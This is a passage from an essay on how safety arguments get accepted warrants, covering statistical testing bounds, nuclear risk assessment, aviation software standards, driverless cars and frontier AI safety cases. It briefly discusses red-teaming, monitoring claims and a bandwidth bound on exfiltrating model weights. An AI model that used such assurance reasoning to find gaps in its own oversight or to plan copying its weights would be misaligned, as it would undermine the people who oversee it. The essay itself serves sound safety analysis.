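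They weigh evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In an example with invented numbers, Rushby supposes that correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, partly because the method of judging the results is poor. A system that passes is then 99.5% likely to be correct, but on the same assumptions it was already 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. A correct system is only about three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so passing adds little support for correctness. If engineers first check that the specification is testable, incorrect systems pass only 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to about seven and a half.

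Each reasoning step can also have a side-claim, which states when the step works. If engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby say that side-claims record when a warrant applies. They acknowledge that side-claims are logically more premises, but separate them because they are often the main source of remaining doubt. So although Assurance 2.0 is deductivist, it keeps something quite like Toulmin's distinction between data and warrants.

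In their manifesto for the method, Bloomfield and Rushby work through a testing argument much like the one about the reactor. The first version goes straight from a test report to a failure rate. They then split it into a fact, that the system passed N tests, and an inference, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. When they consider whether an unreliable system could also have passed N tests, they notice that almost any system will do so eventually if failures along the way don't count. So they change the fact to N successes in a row and no other failures. Trying to make the argument valid led them to a real flaw, but recognizing it required an understanding of testing.

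Bloomfield and Rushby put general knowledge about methods into what they call theories. A theory is a reusable argument about, for example, statistical testing or a way of analysing code. Experts review it once, and engineers then apply it to many systems. It is close to a settled warrant together with its backing. Bloomfield and Rushby think standards bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines.

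In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that AI developers rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They say these methods give very low confidence, and that the field needs theories to get "from something measured to something useful". The lack of such theories is one of their concerns about AI assurance, along with system boundaries that are too narrow and risks that nobody has specified in enough detail.

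Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Assurance 2.0 on a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One of its claims was that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. An objection to the evidence for this claim was unresolved, and they assumed for the exercise that the remaining doubt was minor. They point out that the method doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and that practitioners have to propose thresholds to suit the system and the risk. An argument can therefore satisfy every structural rule of Assurance 2.0 while people still disagree about whether its evidence is good enough.

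### Does a valid argument have better premises?

Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, doubts that formalising safety arguments achieves much. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he considers a pattern that most of them contain: the engineers looked adequately for hazards and dealt with all the hazards they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "the engineers found all the hazards" would make the argument deductive, but Graydon says that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", because the same evidence would then have to support a stronger premise.

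Bloomfield and Rushby could accept all of this. They want the doubt to be in a premise because a reviewer who reads "the engineers found all the hazards" knows what to challenge. They also quote a warning from the computer scientist Cliff Jones that mathematics can at most prove that a program satisfies its formal specification, not that the specification describes anything useful. The disagreement is about whether moving the doubt into a premise helps people find mistakes, which is an empirical question.

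Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments in some way. Few explicitly claimed a benefit, and none had substantial evidence of one. Graydon also points out that fewer people can read an argument in formal logic, and that managers and operators need to understand safety arguments as well as logicians. This is less of a problem for Assurance 2.0, which keeps its claims in ordinary language. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers with their ideas, but they had yet to evaluate the method on significant systems.

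The problem remains when the premises are given numbers. Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. That gives 76.5% in the first case and 0.009% in the second, though they would already have rejected the second argument as unsound. Their arithmetic is better, but the 85% is still an expert's judgement about how well people find hazards in that kind of system.

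### Norton's material theory of induction

If deductive logic can't supply the missing premise, universal rules of induction may not be able to either. The philosopher of science John Norton argued in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no such rules exist. He compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good.

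The difference is that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. On Norton's view, local facts like these license inductive inferences, and no universal schema does.

Like Toulmin, Norton holds that good inferences depend on their subject matter, but his theory gives less authority to the people who work on the subject. A fact about elements makes the bismuth inference good. If every chemist came to believe that all waxes melt at the same temperature, the inference about wax would still be bad. Under Norton's theory, a field's standards can therefore vary without being correct by definition.

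Critics object that Norton's account leads to a regress. Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform. That induction needs a further fact to license it, and someone had to learn that fact too. Norton accepts that each fact needs support from others but denies that this is vicious. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), he compares scientific knowledge to an arch, whose stones hold each other up although none could stay in place alone. This is plausible for chemistry, where many separate results would have to be wrong if elements weren't uniform, but less reassuring for a new field with few results to support one another.

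### What 1,000 clean tests show

The 0.3% in the reactor example depends partly on mathematics that holds in every field and partly on facts about reactors. The mathematics is short. Suppose that each test has the same unknown probability p of failing, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

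(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system goes through 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. The 95% describes how often the method misleads people. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such runs of tests would produce no failures. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what we knew about the system before testing.

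The derivation works equally well for reactors, pumps, vaccines or software, and a statistician who knows nothing about any of them can check it. But the statistician can't tell from the mathematics whether its assumptions are true.

If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, and the 1,000 tests were 100 different tests run ten times each, the repeats are not independent tests. Then n is 100, and the bound is 3%.

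The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real emergencies involve a power cut, none of the tests did, and the system always fails in a power cut. The true failure rate is then at least 1%, more than three times the bound. A million more tests of the same kind with no failures would lower the calculated bound to about three in a million, but the true rate would still be at least 1%.

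To rule out this sort of mistake, reactor engineers need to know what kinds of emergency occur and how often. Medical researchers need to know whether the patients in a trial resemble the people who will take the drug, and AI developers need to know whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use. All three groups use the same formula, but they need quite different evidence to justify using it.

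### The limit at very low failure rates

Even if every assumption holds, the length of a test limits how low a failure rate it can establish. For a machine that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, the bound after T hours without a failure is about 3/T per hour, by the same reasoning. Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft have to be so rare that nobody expects one in the operational life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

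Two papers from 1993 explained why this limit is so hard to avoid. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked at possible shortcuts. One was to model how software becomes more reliable as programmers fix its faults, and extrapolate. They showed that this also takes far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low.

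Another shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version could make up for another's mistakes. If the versions fail independently, it is valid to multiply their failure rates, so two versions that each fail on one input in 100,000 would both fail on only one in ten billion. But to confirm independence by experiment, engineers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which takes as much testing as they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

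In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini consider what a failure-free record allows us to predict. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is T/(T + t). That is 50% when t equals T, so a billion failure-free hours give only even odds of a second billion. For a 95% chance of no failure, we can look ahead only one-nineteenth as long as we have already tested.

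Bloomfield and Rushby say that aircraft would need about a billion hours of testing. Their figure is a third of the one above because they use the same even-odds prediction. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that people can be confident of such low failure rates after any feasible amount of testing only if they were already very confident before the testing began.

That earlier confidence greatly reduces the testing needed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, then n hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also be free of critical failures. Regulators can also start with a few aircraft for a few months and use the growing record to justify more, so they don't need assurance for the whole life of an aircraft type on its first day. With both the earlier confidence and a gradual introduction, 10,000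 hours of testing might be enough.

Reducing the required hours from a billion to 10,000 depends on the 95%, and statistics can't establish whether that figure is justified. In aviation, engineers justify it largely with evidence about how developers specify, write and check their software. If those practices were worse at preventing critical faults than engineers believe, 10,000 hours would not be enough, even though the calculation was correct.

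## How can a warrant be established where none is accepted?

When engineers accept 10,000 hours of testing because the developers wrote the software carefully, they rely on a further rule, that careful development prevents critical faults. Someone can ask what backing that rule has, and then why the backing is any good. These questions stop fairly soon in aviation, but they may go on much longer in a new field, because each answer can depend on another rule that nobody has accepted yet.

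### Where the demand for backing ends

Suppose a developer says that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, because it failed a test of laboratory knowledge. The warrant is that models which fail this test can't give such help. For backing, the developer cites a trial in which amateurs using such models did no better at laboratory tasks than amateurs using a search engine. A challenger could accept the trial's results and still ask why a few days' work by students shows what a determined group could do in a year, and the answer would need its own warrant. *Toulmin's Structure of Arguments*, a guide to Toulmin's model of argument, describes two general ways backing can fail. It may be irrelevant to the warrant, or too weak for the strength of the claim. Either way, the speaker has to add a second argument to support the first.

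Goodnight (1993), in *Legitimation Inferences*, argues that Toulmin's layout has a warrant to connect the data to the claim but nothing to connect the backing to the warrant. The speaker has chosen one kind of backing over others and may have to defend the choice. Often any kind will do, as when the law, the statistics and common opinion all suggest that a man born in Bermuda is a British subject. The choice matters when different kinds of backing lead to different conclusions.

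Goodnight's example is the US Senate's debate over John Tower, whom President George H. W. Bush had nominated as Secretary of Defense. Some of the evidence was in a confidential FBI report, which senators could read but had agreed not to discuss in public, so they argued about standards instead. Tower's supporters wanted something like legal proof and said anonymous allegations fell short of it. His opponents replied that a confirmation was a political judgement and not a trial. The Senate rejected Tower by 53 votes to 47, and only four senators voted against their party. The vote decided the nomination, but it gave the losing side little reason to accept the winners' standards. When an AI developer keeps its test results confidential, public argument is likely to shift in the same way, from the evidence to whose standards count.

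Toulmin never offered an ultimate warrant to support all the others. He thought some warrants were too trivial to need support, such as the rule that anything red is not also black. But he denied that the rule about Swedes and Catholics was "self-authenticating", and a rule about AI safety won't be either. In practice, he said, people who regularly argue about nationality stop at a statute because they agree it is enough, and they accept some warrants provisionally so that they can get on with the argument.

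In *The need for discipline*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2018) describes asking a colleague why she took a certain behaviour in children as evidence for a particular cognitive mechanism. She said that this was how developmental psychologists interpreted it. Nettle thought the answer was realistic but unsatisfactory. In a settled discipline, such an answer may at least stand in for years of research, but in a field without that history it would have little research to support it.

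Toulmin's answer therefore works much less well without a settled community. It still works in part, because people in an argument only need to share some warrants, which they can take from common experience or another science.

### Compact and would-be disciplines

In *Human Understanding*, Toulmin distinguished disciplines by how far their members agree on what they are trying to do. In a compact discipline, such as physics, they agree closely enough to know which problems matter and what would count as solving them. He gave five marks of a compact discipline:

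- Its members organise their work around shared aims that are specific and realistic.
- Those aims place demands on everyone who takes up the work professionally.
- Members give reasons for new concepts and methods by showing how these would serve the shared aims.
- They have professional forums, with recognised procedures for arguing about whether to adopt a change.
- The shared aims determine the criteria by which they judge those arguments.

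A diffuse discipline has these marks only loosely, and a would-be discipline doesn't have them yet, though its members hope it will. Toulmin thought the behavioural sciences of his time were largely would-be disciplines. A field may be in this position because its members have no agreed set of problems, and so no consistent way to test new ideas, or because it lacks professional organisation.

AI safety research has the organisation of a discipline but no agreed criteria for deciding when an argument that a model is safe enough has succeeded, so on this question, at least, it is a would-be discipline.

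More experiments won't necessarily produce an accepted warrant. Toulmin and Leary (1985), in *The Cult of Empiricism in Psychology, and Beyond*, point out that physicists and biologists kept arguing about basic concepts for most of a century after their sciences became experimental, and also about how the experiments related to the larger questions. American psychologists cut this debate short in the early twentieth century and concentrated on collecting results.

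Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a pioneering psychology laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, expected experiments to answer only some of psychology's questions. To study language under strict control, for example, a psychologist would need a nonsense language that the subjects had never met, which would not be a real language. People who test AI models face a similar choice between controlled tests and conditions that resemble actual use.

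Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computers, have also argued about whether their field is a discipline. Hassan (2011), in *Is information systems a discipline?*, uses Toulmin's account to recommend that they agree on their intellectual ideals, develop concepts and theories, draw boundaries and build professional bodies. Hassan also questions the belief that the field has to keep changing because the technology does. AI safety researchers have more reason than most to believe this of their own field, since new models appear every few months, but a rule that holds only for current models can't support a claim about the next one.

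### Testing the rule against known outcomes

The most direct way to establish a warrant is to try it on cases where the answer is already known. In a passage that Goodnight quotes, Toulmin describes scientists applying a new warrant to a series of cases in which they have "independently verified" both the data and the conclusion. A hospital that wants to replace biopsies with a blood test can do this by giving both to the same patients, because the biopsies show who has the disease independently of the blood test.

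An AI developer could check a cheap knowledge test against an expensive trial with amateurs in the same way. Suppose 12 models failed the test and none of them helped the amateurs. If the 12 are independent and representative, the calculation used for the reactor tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 22% on the rule's failure rate.

But this would only establish a rule about what happens in trials. To test a rule about mass casualties directly, researchers would need outcomes from models dangerous enough to cause them, and nobody should try to collect those cases. The people who made the rule may also have chosen the models to test it on, and may have picked ones for which it was likely to work.

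A series of successful trials is also only a record of past cases, like the record of past pumps. Relying on the rule for the next case requires a reason to think that case will resemble the earlier ones. In frontier AI, the next model is often more capable than any in the record, which weakens this reason in the cases where a developer most needs it.

### Borrowing from an established science

A new field can avoid much of this work if an older science already has a suitable warrant. *Wittgenstein and Toulmin's Model of Argument* (Zarębski, 2024) discusses an example from Toulmin's earlier work on physics. If the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a six-foot wall casts a shadow about ten and a half feet deep. This inference depends on the principle that light travels in straight lines. A gardener can rely on the principle without doing any optics. Physicists can also say when it fails,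 such as when light bends on passing from air into water, and anyone who borrows the principle needs to know these exceptions too.

The best-known case of borrowing for a safety claim comes from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion then heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in detail in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), completed a year after the first nuclear test.

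They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. If the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high, and the losses still exceeded the gains. The margin was smallest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but the bombs then under consideration could not come close to heating enough air to that temperature. They also identified another way for the air to lose energy, which would increase the margin.

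In Toulmin's terms, the data were the composition of the air, the energy of the bomb and the assumed reaction rate. The warrant was that a reaction can't spread through a material that loses energy faster than the reaction supplies it. Its backing was the conservation of energy and the theory of radiation, which physicists had tested for decades in settings unrelated to bombs. Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion when Bethe did the first calculation, so there was no record of outcomes to consult, but physicists already largely accepted the warrant.

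Borrowing a warrant from accepted physics can still go wrong. Konopinski and colleagues called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, mainly because they had left out an important reaction, wrongly assuming that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

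The possibility of a mistake like this limits how much confidence a calculation can give. Suppose one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the hazard is real in one in a hundred of those cases. The risk is then about one in 100,000, even if the calculation puts it at one in a trillion.

A field that borrows a method can also omit checks that specialists in the older field know to make. Nettle says that economists ran well-known experiments on generosity without the control conditions an experimental psychologist would have included. Some participants may have misunderstood the rules. Once researchers added the controls, the evidence for concern about other people became much less convincing. An AI company that borrows the controlled trial from medicine or psychology can make the same mistake.

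A general claim that a frontier model is safe could borrow its warrant, as the ignition argument did, only if an accepted theory connected a model's measurable properties with what it will do in new situations. Scientists would need to have tested that theory on many other systems. The theory would have to identify something the harm requires, as a spreading reaction requires surplus energy. It would also have to supply pessimistic values for anything nobody has measured, and its limits would have to be known. Outsiders would need enough information to redo the calculation.

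No such theory exists yet. Researchers do have scaling laws, which use a model's size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it to predict its average error in predicting text. But a lower average error doesn't show whether the model will help with a weapon or deceive its users. People who want to misuse a model also look for ways around the calculation, a problem that nitrogen didn't pose and that better theory might not remove.

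Some narrower claims can already borrow warrants from established fields. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, take up a terabyte, and the connections out of the data centre carry at most a megabyte per second in total. Copying the weights out over those connections would take at least about eleven and a half days. This follows from arithmetic and well-understood facts about networks, assuming the thief can't compress the weights and the engineers haven't missed a connection. It doesn't show whether the model is safe to use.

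### Reasoning outward from clear cases

People who can't agree on a general rule may still agree about particular cases. In the 1970s Toulmin and the ethicist Albert Jonsen worked with a US national commission on research involving human subjects. They noticed that its members often agreed about what researchers should be allowed to do while citing quite different principles. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin defended casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning that starts from such agreement.

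A casuist begins with type cases, in which the right answer is clear, and works out why it is clear. The casuist then considers cases that differ in some respect and asks whether the difference matters. Medieval theologians, for example, condemned anyone who charged interest on a loan to a neighbour in need. Later casuists considered a merchant who could have invested the money profitably instead of lending it, and many concluded that the merchant could accept compensation for the lost profit. They made the rule about interest more precise without first agreeing on a theory of economic justice.

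Comparing hard cases with clear ones suits a would-be discipline. Almost everyone would agree that a model that can't produce a coherent paragraph won't help anyone build a weapon, and that a model that has guided untrained volunteers through every step of making a dangerous virus is not safe to release without safeguards. Reviewers could then consider a model that helps trained biologists but not beginners, and explain which clear case it resembles more and why.

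Jonsen and Toulmin recognised that the method is hard to apply when a type case fits only ambiguously, when two type cases support different answers, or when a case is so new that no type case fits. A frontier model may well present the third difficulty, since reviewers would have no clear case to start from if it had a combination of abilities that no earlier model had.

Casuistry also has a reputation for excusing too much, which the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal did a lot to establish by attacking Jesuit casuists in the 1650s. A series of steps away from a clear case can lead to an unacceptable conclusion even if each step looks harmless. A developer might argue that each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, which caused no trouble. But if ten releases in a row each improve by 20% on some measure of capability, the final model scores about six times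 as high as the one before the series.

A more basic problem with using casuistry for predictions is that thoughtful people can all agree about a case and still be wrong. Their agreement may be the best evidence available in ethics, but it doesn't settle a question of fact, such as whether a model can help someone make a virus.

### Stipulation by an authority

One of Toulmin's examples is a driver called Wilkinson, whom two policemen timed at 45 miles per hour in a built-up area. The warrant for convicting him is that anyone who drives faster than 30 in such an area has committed an offence. Parliament made this rule, so the statute is enough to back it, without any study of earlier drivers.

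An authority can therefore establish a warrant quickly, even when specialists disagree, but this only fully works for warrants that depend on collective decisions. In their textbook, which Goodnight quotes, Toulmin, Rieke and Janik distinguish these from warrants that depend on patterns in nature. Parliament can make it legal to drive at 29, but it can't decide whether a pedestrian hit at that speed will survive. Similarly, a regulator can allow a developer to release any model that passes a certain test, but this doesn't determine whether those models are harmless.

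An authority can decide some of what a safety case needs, including the level of acceptable risk, who has the burden of proof and which kinds of evidence are required. These decisions would settle many arguments about AI safety that more testing can't, provided people accept the authority's right to make them.

People may mistake an official rule for a reliable one. According to Toulmin and Leary, the US Army's intelligence testing programme in the First World War was among the less valid uses of the new psychology, but it passed for a major achievement and helped make the profession respectable. A test that a government requires AI developers to use could gain credibility in the same way, whether or not it detects dangerous models.

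An authority can reduce this danger by requiring every developer to apply the same test, record the result before release and report any harm that follows. The rule would start as a stipulation and acquire a track record, at least for harms common enough to appear in the reports.

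## How did earlier safety-critical technologies get their warrants?

Builders of nuclear reactors, aircraft software and driverless cars have had to claim a level of safety that they couldn't measure directly. Each industry needed a new rule for inferring that level of safety from the evidence it had. Reactor and aircraft engineers eventually got such rules accepted, though on quite different evidence, while developers of driverless cars are still trying to.

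### Nuclear reactors

In the late 1940s, a committee of advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Edward Teller, proposed a simple rule to protect people from reactor accidents. Nobody should live closer to a reactor, in miles, than 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed five miles of uninhabited land on every side. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the rule quickly became unworkable, even at the isolated Hanford site, where the government made plutonium. Regulators relied on engineering judgement instead. They had designers protect each plant against a list of "credible" accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, without calculating how likely any of them was.

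Several people tried to calculate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric proposed estimating the chance of each small malfunction in a chain leading to disaster, and then combining the estimates. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its statisticians didn't know the reactors and its engineers didn't know the statistics. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophe somewhere between one in 10^8 and one in 10^16. The lower figure would mean one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission saw that such numbers wouldn't help and left the whole report unpublished.

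In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, with a team of more than 50 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Their 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors. The team used event trees, which start from a mishap and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. They put failure rates for valves, pumps and people into the trees, then added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a core melt. The warrant was that one may take a total computed this way as roughly the chance of a core melt.

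This only works if the trees include every important sequence and the failures combine as the trees assume. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the core melts only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both pumps, and this disables them together once in 10,000 demands, the true figure is about 100 times higher. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.

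Rasmussen's team examined two plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Officials presented the results with much more confidence than the data allowed. The commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. A press release put a nearby resident's chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

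Critics in Congress complained that this gave a misleading impression of certainty. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. They included some of its past critics and defenders. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound but found many defects in the study. They couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain it had understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, bad statistics and a poor treatment of common-cause failures. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

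Operating experience couldn't settle the matter. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per reactor-year, 200 times the study's estimate. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the risk was well below that bound. Lewis agreed in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. The consultancy Science Applications argued in reply, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but it agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

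In January 1979 the NRC in effect separated the warrant for comparing risks from the warrant for estimating their absolute size. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the study's figure for overall risk unreliable. But it still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs if they took account of the criticisms, but they could not use it to estimate the absolute chance that part of a reactor would fail unless they had adequate data. This distinction was sensible, because an error that affects every sequence equally cancels out in a comparison.

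The NRC had not relied much on the study anyway. A staff survey, which NRC staff lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to the parties in a licensing case, found that the study had played a substantive role in only a few matters and that most of the NRC's letters on the subject had not properly mentioned the uncertainties.

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread their instruments and switched off pumps the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had studied a different make of reactor and had not identified this exact sequence, but they had ranked small coolant leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk when most safety work was about large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't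 reflect this ranking.

Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's historical article *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) credits the accident with rescuing the study. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, agrees that the accident restored the study's credibility, but warns that this outcome makes the method's acceptance look inevitable in hindsight.

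The accident supported only part of the study. If the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one in 500 reactor-years, and the large American reactors had run for less time than that. One accident proves little, but this one counted somewhat against the study's overall number and in favour of its ranking of the dangers, which was the half of the warrant that the NRC had kept.

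General acceptance took much longer. By 1991 the NRC had applied improved methods to five plants, using about 15 more years of data. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) then made it policy to use risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and techniques allowed. It would complement the older design rules, which stayed in force. The NRC acknowledged that analysts still had no fully developed way to account for bad management or operators' wrong actions. It had also concluded that plants' studies of their own risks were not yet a complete basis for regulation.

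Some of these doubts persist. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plants' risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. In August 2026 the NRC was still asking for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) for reviewing such assessments.

### Software in civil aircraft

Aircraft engineers could not calculate a failure rate for software as easily as reactor engineers could for pumps. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, but a software fault is present from the start and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. Aircraft engineers also could not test software for the billion or so hours that a claim about catastrophic failures requires. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes this limit on testing and operating experience as widely accepted.

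Ladkin (2005) cites Edward Adams's analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported in ordinary commercial software between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers can't expect to find faults this rare. Ladkin adds that there is no consensus on what reliability a developer may claim after testing.

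The aviation industry agreed on how developers of airborne software should work. In 1982 RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards, published the first of the DO-178 documents. The third version, DO-178B (1992), sorted software by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from Level A, where it could contribute to a catastrophe, to Level E, where it had no effect on safety and developers had no objectives to meet. At every level except E, developers had to show, for example, that they had traced the software's requirements back to those of the aircraft and kept control of different versions. At the highest levels, someone independent also had to check much of the work.

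For about two decades, compliance with DO-178B was the main way to get software approved for commercial aircraft (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). The next version, DO-178C, came out in 2011 and made few fundamental changes.

The warrant behind all this is that one may take software that meets the objectives for its level to be acceptably safe. DO-178C never argues for it. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the missing argument for the US Federal Aviation Administration. For Level D, the lowest level with objectives, its main steps are as follows:

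1. The software's high-level requirements properly develop the requirements that the aircraft's designers gave it.
2. The finished code properly carries out those high-level requirements.
3. Therefore the software is correct.
4. Therefore it performs its function at an acceptable level of safety.

A second argument, about planning, checking, version control and quality assurance, gives reasons to trust the evidence for the first two steps.

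Software can do exactly what its requirements say and still cause an accident. Holloway and Graydon show that inferring safety from correctness works only because of a separate process outside DO-178C. In that process, safety engineers decide what the aircraft needs from its software, review any requirements that the developers add, and choose the software's level. If the requirements include everything that safety depends on, software that meets them is safe. McDermid (2002) similarly points out that software contains no dangerous energy or poison, so it can only be safe or unsafe as part of a larger system.

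The separate process failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed down the noses of two of these aircraft after false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died. The software followed its requirements, but Boeing's engineers had written bad ones and had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. Aviation's rule depends on good requirements, and frontier AI developers would have difficulty borrowing it because nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model must do to be safe.

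Holloway and Graydon also had trouble finding the reasons for individual objectives. They chose not to guess, so where DO-178C and its supporting documents gave no reason, they could write only a trivial warrant. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little about why, which left the warrant without shared backing. They agreed even less about why an objective belonged to one level and not another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this lack of agreement is one reason developers report different treatment from different assessors.

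The disagreement extends across industries. In "Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?" (2001), John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York compared standards from several industries and found that they recommended different development methods for equally critical software. They also found little published evidence that following any of the standards produced the failure rates people associated with it. McDermid and Pumfrey wanted developers to rely more on evidence about the software itself. Their criticism of the standards is hard to answer, because a standard can require a lot of work without anyone knowing how much each part of it reduces the risk.

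The best evidence for DO-178 is the service record of airliners, which have flown for decades with software developed under the standard. The worst accidents involving that software, like those of the 737 MAX, came from bad requirements. This record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, including the separate safety process, the pilots and the investigation of incidents, but it's much weaker evidence for any particular objective. Almost all airliner software has followed the same standard, so there is no comparable group of aircraft whose developers left an objective out.

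### Automated vehicles

Car makers had a set of accepted warrants, but many of them depended on a person driving. Under ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers rate a hazard partly by how easily the driver could keep control, but an empty car has no driver. American federal rules likewise require a foot control for the brakes, which serves little purpose when a computer is driving.

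Driving tests rest on a similar assumption. An examiner watches someone drive for perhaps half an hour and infers that they can cope with years of traffic. This is reasonable for human beings, because the examiner can assume that they recognise a child in a Halloween costume and want to stay alive, but a computer could pass the same test without that ability or that motive.

A sensible rule for human drivers can be dangerous when a machine follows it. After a collision, a driver should normally move out of the traffic. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have looked for her before moving.

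One alternative is to infer safety from miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the developer changes the software during that time, it also has to justify counting the earlier miles.

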